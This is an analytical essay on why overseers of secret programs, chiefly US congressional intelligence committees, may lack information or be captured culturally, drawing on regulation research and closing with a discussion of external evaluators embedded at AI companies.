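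Members can ask for more information. In the R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill*, Mieke Eoyang, a former House intelligence committee staff member, compares these exchanges to "a game of 20 questions" in which agency leaders answer only precisely worded questions. One typical reply was "We don't do that under that authority." If a member asked whether an agency collects certain records under one law, and it collects them under another, this reply would be true but would leave the member thinking the agency doesn't collect them.

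A legislator who is new to intelligence often does not know enough to ask useful questions. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, but only if the player knows roughly what the possibilities are. Agencies also have a lot of freedom in deciding what to volunteer. A CIA study of how agencies shared intelligence with Congress found that the two sides agreed on ground rules soon after the committees began work, but never wrote them down. Twenty years later there were still no formal rules.

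Sturtevant nevertheless thought the committee did an effective job, mainly because its staff could compare agencies. Her former budget director had told her to look at the "seams" between budgets, where two agencies might be paying for the same thing or each leaving a task to the other. For example, at least four military services and four national intelligence organizations had airborne reconnaissance programs. Staff liked to ask a program manager about similar work at another agency, and the manager often had not heard of it.

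Comparing agencies gives overseers some independent information, since two agencies that describe the same subject separately may contradict each other. But comparison is better at exposing duplication than danger or illegality, and a committee that oversaw only one program would have nothing to compare it with. Sturtevant was also judging her own work.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, they look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they make rules that help citizens and interest groups watch the agency, and they step in when somebody complains.

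McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers "fire alarm" oversight, in which it responds to complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, in which it looks for violations itself. Patrols use up time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong. With alarms, other people do most of the watching, and a legislator who responds can take credit with whoever complained. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's related point that members get little electoral reward for time spent on oversight. Congress may therefore seem to neglect its duties when it is just waiting for complaints.

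Hall and Miler (2008) stress that after an alarm, individual legislators still have to decide whether to intervene. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Selin opens with an alarm from July 2019, when ProPublica reported that Border Patrol agents were joking about migrants' deaths in a secret Facebook group. The posts were not classified, so reporters could publish them and members of Congress could discuss them in public.

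Some warnings about a classified program can still reach its overseers. A contractor that loses a competition for secret work can complain to a cleared committee, and so can a rival agency that wants the program's money. Neighbours will notice an explosion. Employees know the most, but they may lose their clearances or face prosecution if they tell the wrong person. Classification most completely prevents complaints from outsiders who do not know that the program has harmed them.

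The complaints that still reach a cleared committee are therefore likely to be about money and territory more often than about harm to outsiders. A committee could respond conscientiously to every complaint and still miss the abuses the public would care about most. To find those, it has to inspect programs without waiting for a complaint. That takes more staff time, and in 1992 the committee had only Sturtevant and a few colleagues to do it.

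Secrecy also protects the committee from alarms about its own work. Talking Points Memo interviewed Vicki Divoll, a former general counsel of the Senate committee, for an article on intelligence oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* recounts that the committee refused to let her speak on the record about how it functioned because it considered the information "committee sensitive".

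### What a quiet year is worth

Legislators who are used to being warned about problems may come to treat silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a warning would have been if something were wrong.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 programs have a serious problem, that there are no false alarms, and that in open government an alarm sounds within a year for half of the programs with a problem. After a year, 90 programs remain without an alarm, and 10 of them have a serious problem. A year without an alarm therefore lowers the chance that a program has a serious problem from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

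Now suppose that the programs are secret and an alarm sounds for only 5 percent of those with a problem. One alarm sounds and 99 programs stay quiet, of which 19 have a serious problem. The chance of a problem after a quiet year is about 19 percent, so the silence has told the overseer almost nothing. If p is the chance of a problem beforehand and a is the chance that a problem would set off an alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a problem after silence:

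p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)]

An overseer who treats silence from a secret program like silence from an open one will estimate the chance of a problem at 11 percent when it should be 19 percent. This error grows over time. The table assumes that a problem lasts until someone exposes it and that each year brings a new chance of an alarm.

| Quiet years in a row | Chance of a serious problem, open program | Chance of a serious problem, secret program |
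|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 13% |

After five quiet years, an overseer who finds a secret program's quiet as reassuring as an open program's thinks the risk is below 1 percent when it is still 16 percent. A secret program would have to stay quiet for more than thirteen years to justify as much reassurance as one quiet year from an open program. Experienced members may be especially likely to make this mistake because they have seen more quiet years.

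In practice nobody knows how likely an alarm is. A committee could estimate this roughly by listing the serious problems that eventually came to light in its programs and checking how many it had heard about within a year, and from whom. The estimate would probably be too high, because the list would leave out problems that nobody has discovered yet.

### Assuming the worst

An overseer could instead assume the worst whenever officials withhold something. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this skepticism leads to nearly full disclosure. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) introduces the subject with a furnace salesman whose chart makes one model look cheap over its lifetime. A wary customer would wonder what the salesman's other charts show.

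Suppose a program has run a test with possible scores from 1, the worst, to 10, all equally likely. Officials can show the committee the score or withhold it, but they cannot forge it, and the committee knows that the test took place. If officials always withheld the score, the committee would expect the average, 5.5. Officials with a 6 or higher would then gain by showing theirs. Once they do, a withheld score must be between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so officials with a 4 or 5 show theirs too. The remaining scores average 2, so officials with a 3 have a reason to show theirs, and then so do those with a 2. Only officials with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their score, and the committee can infer it from their silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

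The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling can stop partway when the listener does not know whether the evidence exists. Suppose the committee thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that officials ran the test, and officials who did not run it cannot prove that they didn't. Silence now has an innocent explanation, so officials with a score of 5 or higher still show it, but those with a 1, 2, 3 or 4 do better by keeping quiet. A committee that hears nothing estimates the program's quality at about 4.6, because about 71 percent of silent programs have not run the test. A program that scored 1 can therefore appear only slightly below average.

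Eoyang's account of briefings resembles Dye's case. A member who hears that an agency does not do something "under that authority" cannot assume the worst about that answer without knowing that another authority might exist. More time may not solve the problem. *Persuasion and Pricing* (Eső and Wallace, 2016) models a buyer and a seller who can keep acquiring evidence over many rounds, and each side discloses what helps it and conceals what would help the other.

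Classification gives officials further innocent reasons to withhold information. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019), intelligence agencies deeply distrust Congress and commonly assume that it cannot keep secrets. An official who believes this might withhold a good result as readily as a bad one. A sceptical committee also has to be willing to act. Members who think a program is vital to national defense will hesitate to cut its budget over a report that may not exist, and officials can count on that hesitation.

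If the committee could be 90 percent sure that the test had taken place, officials would gain by hiding the result only if it was a 1 or a 2. Congress could probably reduce concealment fairly easily by requiring a program to register each major test before running it, along with a date for reporting the result. The committee would then know which results to ask for. Registration would not help with tests that officials decided never to run.

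### Overseers who cannot judge for themselves

Even full disclosure is of little use to an overseer who cannot understand it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has studied this problem, including in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), a chapter that begins with the debate over how to regulate banks after the 2007 financial crisis. Weber uses the term "complexity capture" for a similar dependence on industry for information in *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (2012).

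*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) presents a formal model in which a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the subject, the more the outcome favours the firm, even if no one takes a bribe.

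A much simpler calculation than McCarty's shows why an honest overseer might defer to the program. Suppose an overseer who decides alone typically misses the best policy for the public by a distance e, through ignorance. An overseer who follows the program's advice misses it by b, the distance between the policy the program wants and the best one for the public. The overseer should defer whenever b is smaller than e. If b is 3 and e is 2, the overseer does better alone. If the technology becomes more complex and e rises to 5, the overseer does better by deferring, even though the program's aims have not changed.

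To outsiders, this overseer would look like a champion of the program. The overseer could become independent again without matching the program's expertise. Technical staff who reduced e from 5 to 2.5 would be enough, because 2.5 is less than 3.

As Moss and Carpenter summarise McCarty's work, relying on industry may sometimes serve the public better than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated. They also warn that dividing oversight among several bodies, which makes it harder to buy their silence, may spread expertise so thinly that each body depends even more on insiders. A second cleared committee without any engineers might therefore add little oversight, because it too would rely on the program's briefings.

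McCarty's model also predicts that a firm will invest less in regulating itself when it and the agency want different things, because it fears that the agency will use the firm's work for the agency's own ends. A secret program might similarly run fewer safety tests if its officials expected the committee to turn every bad result into a new restriction. Appointing tougher overseers to prevent capture could therefore leave a committee that depends on the program's own tests knowing less than a friendlier one would.

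### Restoring independent information

Scholars have long disagreed about how far oversight can make up for an agency's greater expertise. According to Lupia and McCubbins's *Learning from Oversight* (1994), some assume that bureaucrats will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, while others assume that oversight is sufficient to deal with this. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, but it covers the executive branch in general. The evidence on secret programs is thinner and consists largely of individual cases and practitioners' opinions.

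Audits can give overseers facts that program officials did not select. In the invented example, suppose an audit would catch a serious problem 60 percent of the time. If it found nothing, the risk would fall from 20 percent to about 9 percent, which is more reassuring than a quiet year in open government. Congress has its own auditing arm, now called the Government Accountability Office. But the R Street Institute article reports that the oversight committees themselves barred the office from investigating intelligence programs when the work involved sources and methods. The committees thus chose some of their dependence on program officials, perhaps to protect secrets or their own near-exclusive jurisdiction.

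An inspector general audits an agency from inside. Congress gave the CIA an independent one in 1989, after the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran convinced legislators that the agency would not police itself well enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the inspector general must inform the committees of significant problems and send them a report twice a year. This gives a committee a second source inside the agency, although the president appoints the inspector general. The law also calls for the inspector general of the whole intelligence community to have "prior experience in the field of intelligence or national security", as quoted in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Mr. Christopher Fox* (2025). Such experience helps an inspector understand the work, but it also means that inspectors tend to come from the community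 they oversee.

Technical staff who can run their own tests would most directly address the problem in McCarty's model, because the overseer would no longer learn only from the program's efforts. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar that compares three public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were more independent of the industries they regulated and had built up their own scientific expertise. With so few agencies, it is hard to tell whether expertise led to independence or the reverse, since an independent agency may find it easier to hire good scientists. Moss and Carpenter also cite American drug regulation as a case where regulators have overcome the constraints of complexity. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a new drug, and Congress could similarly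 withhold money for a program's next stage until the program passed tests designed by the committee's staff.

Hiring such staff is difficult because most people with the right clearances and experience have worked for the agencies. McCarty recommends career paths and training that are more independent of the regulated industry. For a cleared committee, that might mean recruiting scientists from universities and paying for their clearances, then waiting while they learn the program.

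Competing cleared experts could tell members what to ask, so that members would not have to guess. Wagner makes related proposals for open regulation, including appointed advocates for groups that cannot afford to take part and contests between the dominant interests to cut through excess information. The cleared experts would need to be independent of the program, like the third party in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme. Sturtevant's comparisons between agencies are the closest thing to evidence that such competition informs a cleared committee, but they are based on one staff member's experience.

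Insiders can report problems that no overseer would have thought to ask about, if they can do so safely. Diane Roark, a Republican staff member on the House intelligence committee from 1985 to 2003, attracted considerable hostility from the agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Diane Roark and the Drama of Intelligence Oversight*. Prosecutors later charged Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official who had taken concerns about the agency to her, with unlawfully keeping national defense information. The felony charges collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but anyone at the agency considering approaching a committee could see what had happened to him. Legal protection that arrives after years of investigation probably does little to make insiders more likely to report problems.

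All these remedies require more people to know about the program. Agencies believe that Congress leaks, but their belief does not establish how often it does. The extra risk of leaks depends on who gets access. Adding twenty auditors to a program that employs thousands only slightly increases the number of people who could leak, but each auditor may see much more of the program than a typical employee.

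Oversight also takes time. Good Authority reports that the Department of Homeland Security spent 66 work years answering congressional questions in 2009 and gave more than 2,000 briefings. That is a tiny share of the work of more than 200,000 employees, although much of the burden probably fell on senior officials. Congress may also have learned less from those briefings than it would have from a few good audits. Outside review does not always slow a program down. In Sturtevant's time, the agencies took eighteen months to prepare a budget, and some of the justifications were out of date by the time it reached the committee. Her colleagues could redirect the money using current information.

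## Identity, status and relationships in a closed committee

An overseer who wants no favours from a program, and has independent information about it, may still side with it because of the people who work there. This is cultural capture, which works through shared identity, the status of the people overseen, and personal relationships. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, used the idea to explain why American bank regulators kept loosening their rules in the two decades before the crash of 2008. Many of them seem to have sincerely believed that the policies banks wanted were good for the public, and Kwak suggests this was partly because of who was making the arguments.

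Suppose a regulator meets an investment bank's lawyer. He may trust her because they went to the same law school. He may be impressed that she earns several times as much as he does, and he may want to stay on good terms because their children go to school together. Kwak treats these as separate influences because each can operate without the others.

### A clearance as membership of a group

People favour members of their own group even when the group is based on something trivial. In a 2009 experiment that Kwak cites, Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li sorted volunteers by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The volunteers then gave more money to members of their own group. They were also 19 percent more likely to reward a fellow member for behaving well and, most importantly for oversight, 13 percent less likely to punish one for behaving badly.

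Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier found a similar effect in real groups in the Swiss army's joint training program for officers. The army assigned trainees to platoons at random, so platoon-mates had not chosen one another for shared tastes or backgrounds. They still trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees, and were more trustworthy toward their platoon-mates.

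Getting a security clearance is a little like joining a platoon. Candidates undergo an investigation of their past, learn code words, and can then discuss the work only with other cleared people. This group includes program officials but excludes a legislator's constituents, most of their colleagues and every reporter. A committee member may therefore find it easier to believe a program manager than an outside critic who "doesn't know the facts". This is an inference from research on platoons and on groups formed by taste in painters, and a clearance could have a weaker effect than either.

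Legislators also belong to other groups, such as a party, a state and Congress itself. Psychologists who study social identity think that a person acts on whichever membership is most prominent at the time. Legislators probably see themselves as elected representatives at a public hearing, but in a secure room full of officials they may see themselves as people trusted with the nation's secrets.

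How overseers see their own job also matters. Kwak contrasts a regulator who sees herself as a sophisticated steward of efficient markets with one who sees herself as defending the "little guy". Both may want ordinary people to be better off, but the first will be more receptive to a bank's argument that higher late fees make credit cheaper overall. Before 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect consumers from banks, so few people became bank regulators to do that. By contrast, people who join the Environmental Protection Agency often have strong views about protecting the environment. The equivalent for a cleared committee would be members and staff who joined to protect civil liberties or public safety.

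### Deference to scientists and commanders

Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel (1998) gave volunteers a trivia quiz and then awarded some of them "star" status. The volunteers thought the quiz had decided who became a star, but the assignment was effectively random. They then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. Players offered more to the stars. Kwak concedes that players might have thought that people who are good at trivia deserve more or would refuse a low offer. In later market experiments, high-status players still did better when everyone could see that their status was random.

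People also imitate those they admire in matters unrelated to the reason for the admiration. Kwak quotes an observation that in one community "great turtle hunters" get more of a hearing in public affairs, although hunting turtles is no direct sign of political skill. A committee may give the same kind of extra hearing to a distinguished physicist or general who briefs it. It can reasonably defer to the physicist about whether a device will work, but it has much less reason to defer about how much danger the people living nearby should accept. The committee may not notice when a briefing moves from one question to the other.

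Overseers are most tempted to defer when they cannot follow the technical argument. Bank regulators, for example, had to decide whether to let banks use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. The old rules were obviously crude, since they treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan. Nobody had tested the new approach in practice, but famous economists supported it. Regulators who did not understand the mathematics could still rely on the prestige of its supporters, including Nobel Prize winners.

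Secret programs have had equally impressive advocates. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the atomic bomb project. The three officials needed the House to approve money without knowing what it was for, and the leaders agreed to help. Few politicians would have found it easy to refuse those three men. But the country was at war, and the House leaders may simply have thought the project was worth the money.

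In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak doubts that government itself can cause cultural capture. His reasons are that Americans hold government in low regard and that it has no interest of its own, though he allows that some agencies do. Low regard is a good objection for an ordinary bureau but not for the armed forces, which Americans have trusted much more than Congress for decades.

### People who will be back next month

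Most people find it harder to act against someone they see regularly. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on how productive the cashiers immediately behind her were, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared between cashiers whose shifts seldom overlapped, which suggests that they cared about the opinion of people they would meet again.

Even one pleasant meeting can shift someone's sympathies. The financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a Treasury briefing in 2009 where the only material benefit was cookies. He left more sympathetic to the officials and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little". Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite suggest that regulators also cooperate with firms to avoid conflict in their working lives.

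These pressures could favour anyone who attends meetings often enough, but Kwak argues that in financial regulation the banks attend most. Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, estimated in 2011 that more than 90 percent of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations. A cleared committee's meetings may be even more one-sided. Rival agencies sometimes attend, but people whom the program might harm almost never do. If a member asks a hostile question, the only witnesses are officials who have to come back next month and colleagues who may have wanted a quiet meeting.

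The members' wish for good relations could also lead them to question the program harder, if a respected chair expected it. Familiarity also helps oversight, since officials will tell people they trust things they would never put in a written answer. Kwak accepts that close relationships promote useful cooperation, and doubts that anyone could or should remove the human element from regulation.

### When cultural capture is most likely

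Kwak lists five conditions that make cultural capture a particularly important source of influence. All of them have existed in secret programs.

- **Similarity between overseers and the people they oversee.** The Intercept's *Lobbyists for Spies Appointed To Oversee Spying* describes Will Hurd, a former CIA officer who became chairman of a House subcommittee on information technology soon after winning his seat. Its subjects included the National Security Agency's data collection.
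- **A social purpose that overseers can share.** Scientists and officials began the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first.
- **High social, cultural or intellectual status.** Several of that project's leading scientists, including Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, had already won the Nobel Prize.
- **Many social ties.** Mieke Eoyang, the former House intelligence committee staff member, told reporters that colleagues from the agencies could find things out because they still knew people there.
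- **Technical complexity, with no clear view of who benefits from each option.** The Corona spy satellite first returned film from orbit in August 1960, after about a dozen failures. A legislator who wanted to know whether to cancel it after the tenth would have had to ask the engineers who were building it.

Corona later produced a great deal of valuable intelligence, so an overseer who trusted its engineers would have been right. Kwak's conditions make trust and admiration more likely to influence an overseer, but the overseer's conclusion can still be correct.

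Kwak also argues that cultural influence matters more when material influence is blocked. If bribes were legal, they would be the simplest and surest way for an industry to get what it wanted. As bribes become illegal, difficult or open to public scrutiny, the industry has more reason to rely on prestige and friendship. A security officer may ask a staff member about an unexplained gift, but staff don't have to report feeling proud to be part of something important. A program whose officials are scrupulous about money might therefore still be quite effective at capturing its overseers culturally, even if nobody intends it.

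The two kinds of influence can also support each other. A regulator who believes she protects ordinary people will feel uncomfortable siding with a bank for the sake of her career. If she comes to believe that what the bank wants is good for them, the discomfort goes away. Stricter rules on later employment would then remove one motive for adopting that belief, though people who already held it might keep it.

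### A survey of financial supervisors

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories and anecdotes. In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014), both employed by the Dutch central bank, tried to measure identification among working supervisors. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone responsible for financial supervision at the bank and at the Dutch financial conduct regulator, and analysed 254 responses.

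Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale. The statements measuring identification with the financial sector included "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult" and one about usually saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector. The average score was 3.2, below the middle of the scale. On a separate set of questions about how strongly they identified with being a supervisor, the average was 4.5.

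Performance was harder to measure. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not obtain ratings from managers, so they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them. The average answer was 6.1 out of 7, and the answers correlated at only 0.17 with the annual evaluations that some respondents reported.

Supervisors who had worked longer in the financial sector identified with it somewhat more. After adjustment for other factors, those who identified with it more rated their performance lower (standardized coefficient −0.17). A supervisor one standard deviation above average on identification would score about 0.12 points lower on the seven-point performance scale. Without the adjustments, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was weaker partly because supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession,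 which was associated with higher performance ratings.

The most useful result concerns this professional identity. Let z be how far a supervisor's professional identification lies above or below the average, in standard deviations. In Veltrop and de Haan's final model, the association between identifying with the sector and performance is

−0.20 + 0.17z

That comes to −0.37 for a supervisor one standard deviation below average on professional identification, and −0.03, or practically nothing, for one who is one standard deviation above. A supervisor could apparently feel close to bankers without doing the job worse, as long as being a supervisor was also an important part of their identity. Veltrop and de Haan recommend building this identity through training courses and professional associations.

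The survey shows associations at a single point in time, so struggling supervisors may have turned to the industry for a sense of belonging. A bigger weakness is that the survey didn't measure whether supervisors treated banks leniently. If a whole agency has become sympathetic to the industry, a boss there may be pleased with a supervisor who shares that sympathy. A study of a cleared committee would face the same problem if it relied on the chair's opinion of the staff.

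Veltrop and de Haan also doubt that rotating supervisors between posts would help because, they say, identification with the sector did not depend on time spent at the supervisory agency. But their own regression shows a small but statistically significant rise in identification among supervisors who had served longer, as advocates of rotation would expect. Baxter, one of those advocates, compares the practice to the way well-run companies move their executives around.

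Legislators could easily be asked the "we" and "they" question, but their answers would be harder to interpret than those of a bank's overseers, because members of Congress and the CIA serve the same country. In an interview published by the CIA, Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, recalled arguing that certain CIA programs "were not being utilized to their full potential". His example was "our kinetic strike capability", meaning the ability to attack people or targets with weapons. He may have used "our" only to mean American. A survey of legislators would therefore have to distinguish loyalty to the program from ordinary patriotism.

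### Where committee staff come from

In *Spooks on the Hill* (2017), the news company McClatchy examined the backgrounds of professional staff who worked for the two intelligence committees between 2001 and 2017. Reporters found intelligence backgrounds for more than 50 of 132 Senate staff and nearly 50 of 135 House staff, more than a third of each group. They relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles and public records, and could not determine whether dozens of people had worked in intelligence. Former staff thought the true share was higher. Eric Chapman guessed about half on the Senate committee, and Eoyang guessed two-thirds to three-quarters on the House committee. One former staff director said "all but a couple" of his professional staff had come from the agencies.

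Other committee staff have come from contractors. The Intercept reports that Jeffrey Shockey, who became staff director of the House committee, had earned more than $1.2 million the year before as a lobbyist with clients including Boeing and Northrop Grumman. His firm was due to pay him another $1.1 million for leaving. Robert Kadlec, the Senate committee's deputy staff director, had earned $451,000 advising companies that included a National Security Agency contractor. The reporters picked these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common such backgrounds were.

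None of these figures shows that former insiders oversee the agencies more gently. McClatchy did not compare their work with that of other staff, or the committees with others in Congress, such as the agriculture committees, which also hire people from the industry they oversee. It also counted someone who spent a year at an agency the same as someone who spent twenty. Among the Dutch supervisors, the correlation between years in the industry and identification with it was 0.17, so those years accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in identification. If intelligence staff are similar, we can tell very little about their loyalties from where they used to work.

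Some former insiders have resisted pressure. Fred Fleitz, a CIA analyst who moved to the House committee's staff, said he was "sort of appalled" when a CIA official pressed him in 2009 to go along with the agency's analysis of Iran's nuclear program. People who know an agency well also know which questions will embarrass it. The agencies seem to think that staff are worth cultivating. A former staff member told McClatchy that the agencies treated visiting staff "as royalty".

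The lack of staff from other backgrounds may matter more than the number of former insiders. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2013 that it was hard to think of an intelligence committee staff member who had come from a career devoted to civil liberties, government accountability or privacy. A few such people would give committee members a second group to identify with.

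### Overseers who move in

Some overseers spend every working day with the people they oversee. The main regulator of a large American bank typically keeps a group of examiners on the bank's premises. They can see how the bank really makes decisions and question traders directly, but they also share the traders' daily life. Kwak describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, who replied, "No, I'm one of you." The person worked for the bank's regulator.

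In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University to review its supervision of banks. Beim wrote that a number of people believed supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks" and had been less aggressive in finding problems or following them up. ProMarket also describes the case of Carmen Segarra, an examiner who secretly recorded her colleagues before the New York Fed fired her. She had concluded that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and on one recording her supervisor asks, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" Segarra sued, alleging that the New York Fed had fired her because of that finding. Beim's review is better evidence of a general problem than Segarra's case, but it reports people's beliefs about supervision and does not compare resident examiners with visiting ones.

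AI companies have recently begun to admit resident evaluators, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for the practice. Outside groups used to test a model shortly before its release, but some serious risks arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by testing a finished model.

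In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

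A ban on owning shares guards against economic capture but has no effect on friendships. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because some of its staff have, by METR's own disclosure, "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest. METR's disclosure documents two of Kwak's five conditions, similarity and social ties, but it is not evidence that METR has been lenient.

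OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organizations in November 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that the program falls far short of the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The terms differ between evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out some of them:

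- Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks, and the company must approve each of them.
- Transluce will accept no payment, although OpenAI will provide computing power and office space.
- OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.
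- Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule protects employees who speak loosely and guards against misunderstandings. But casual conversation is one of the main things an evaluator gains by working inside a company, and it is also how sympathy develops. Over lunch, an evaluator could hear the company's explanation for a problem, find it persuasive, and be unable to show outsiders why.

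A cleared committee could have the same right to describe its own working conditions. Each year, members could state how many requests for access the program had refused, without revealing what they had asked to see. Short stays like those at OpenAI might also limit overseers' sympathy for the people they oversee, though an evaluator who leaves after six weeks will learn less than an examiner who stays for years. As a compromise, resident overseers could collect the evidence, and colleagues who have never met the program's staff could decide what it means.

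### Capture or honest persuasion

Kwak acknowledges the main objection to his theory, that bank regulators may have favoured deregulation because they found the arguments for it convincing. Respected economists believed that free financial markets would make credit cheaper and more widely available, and presidents who agreed with them appointed regulators who already held that view. A bad outcome does not prove that the policy was unreasonable when regulators chose it. Kwak accepts that in most cases it is impossible to prove that cultural capture was decisive, because people always have several reasons for what they believe.

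Kwak replies that persuasion itself needs explaining. Experts disagreed about deregulation at the time, and few regulators could assess the technical arguments themselves. He thinks it naive to expect the better argument to win on merit alone in those conditions. People fall back on signals such as a speaker's credentials or how much they trust the speaker, and those signals favoured the banks. He adds that ignoring cultural capture because it is hard to test would leave government with little protection against anything but bribery.

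The possibility that prestige or friendship influences legislators' views of a program is a good reason to take precautions, but it is not evidence of capture in any particular case. A theory that can explain every sincere agreement with a program by prestige or friendship may fail to distinguish capture from agreement on the merits. A legislator's sincere opposition could have similar causes, such as admiration for a famous critic.

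Some evidence could help distinguish the two explanations. An overseer who was persuaded by the facts should change course when the facts change, whereas Kwak expects beliefs based on identity or status to be "sticky". If a committee keeps defending a program after its main technical claim has failed, that suggests cultural capture, though stubbornness or party loyalty could also explain it. Staff could also assess some of the program's proposals without knowing who wrote them. If they approved a proposal from a famous laboratory but rejected the same proposal without the laboratory's name, the name had influenced them.

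### Institutional contrarians

Kwak suggests giving agencies independent devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view. He cites the legal scholars Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz, who call people in such roles "regulatory contrarians". Contrarians do not need the power to overrule anyone, because their purpose is to make regulators defend their positions with evidence and rely less on how they feel about the people involved.

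Some experimental evidence supports this. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked people playing the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit to list the weaknesses in their own case. Doing so removed each side's bias in its own favour and made it easier for them to settle. Outside critics are probably not enough. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the world's financial system less stable. A vice chair of the Federal Reserve and a former Treasury secretary criticized him strongly, but nobody at the conference had a duty to answer him, and policy did not change.

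A cleared committee's contrarian office might consist of two or three people with full access to the program's records. Before each major vote on money or authority, they would write the best case against the program's request, and the committee would have to answer in writing. They would need to be as independent of the program as the third party in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme. They would also need some protection from the committee, since a chair who supported the program might otherwise replace them with people who raised only minor objections. Veltrop and de Haan's results suggest choosing people who already take pride in a sceptical profession, such as auditing or safety engineering.

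An official contrarian's objections can become a ritual. Members may stop listening to an office that they know objects to everything, or feel that they have considered the risks because somebody read them out. Congress could give the office an audience beyond the committee by requiring it to send its objections to the party leaders as well, and by setting a date for declassifying them. But the record of such offices is mixed. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after failing to foresee the Arab attack of October 1973, yet the agency also failed to foresee Hamas's attack in October 2023.

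## How secrecy and threats change judgement

In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter accused the US Federal Reserve of having internalised the "objectives, concerns, world view and fears of the financial community", as Varma quotes him in *Buiter on the central banks*. Buiter called this "cognitive regulatory capture". His examples were the Fed's part in rescuing the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and its emergency response to falling markets in January 2008. Kwak quotes him describing officials as absorbing the industry's view of reality "as if by osmosis".

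Cognitive capture here means a change in how an overseer weighs evidence and risk. Some writers treat it as the same thing as cultural capture, and osmosis does sound much like shared identity and friendship, but the meaning here is narrower. A committee member who admires a program's chief engineer may approve the engineer's proposals but become more critical when someone else takes over. A member who has come to believe that secret reports are better than public ones, and that any delay helps the enemy, will be just as lenient with the next engineer.

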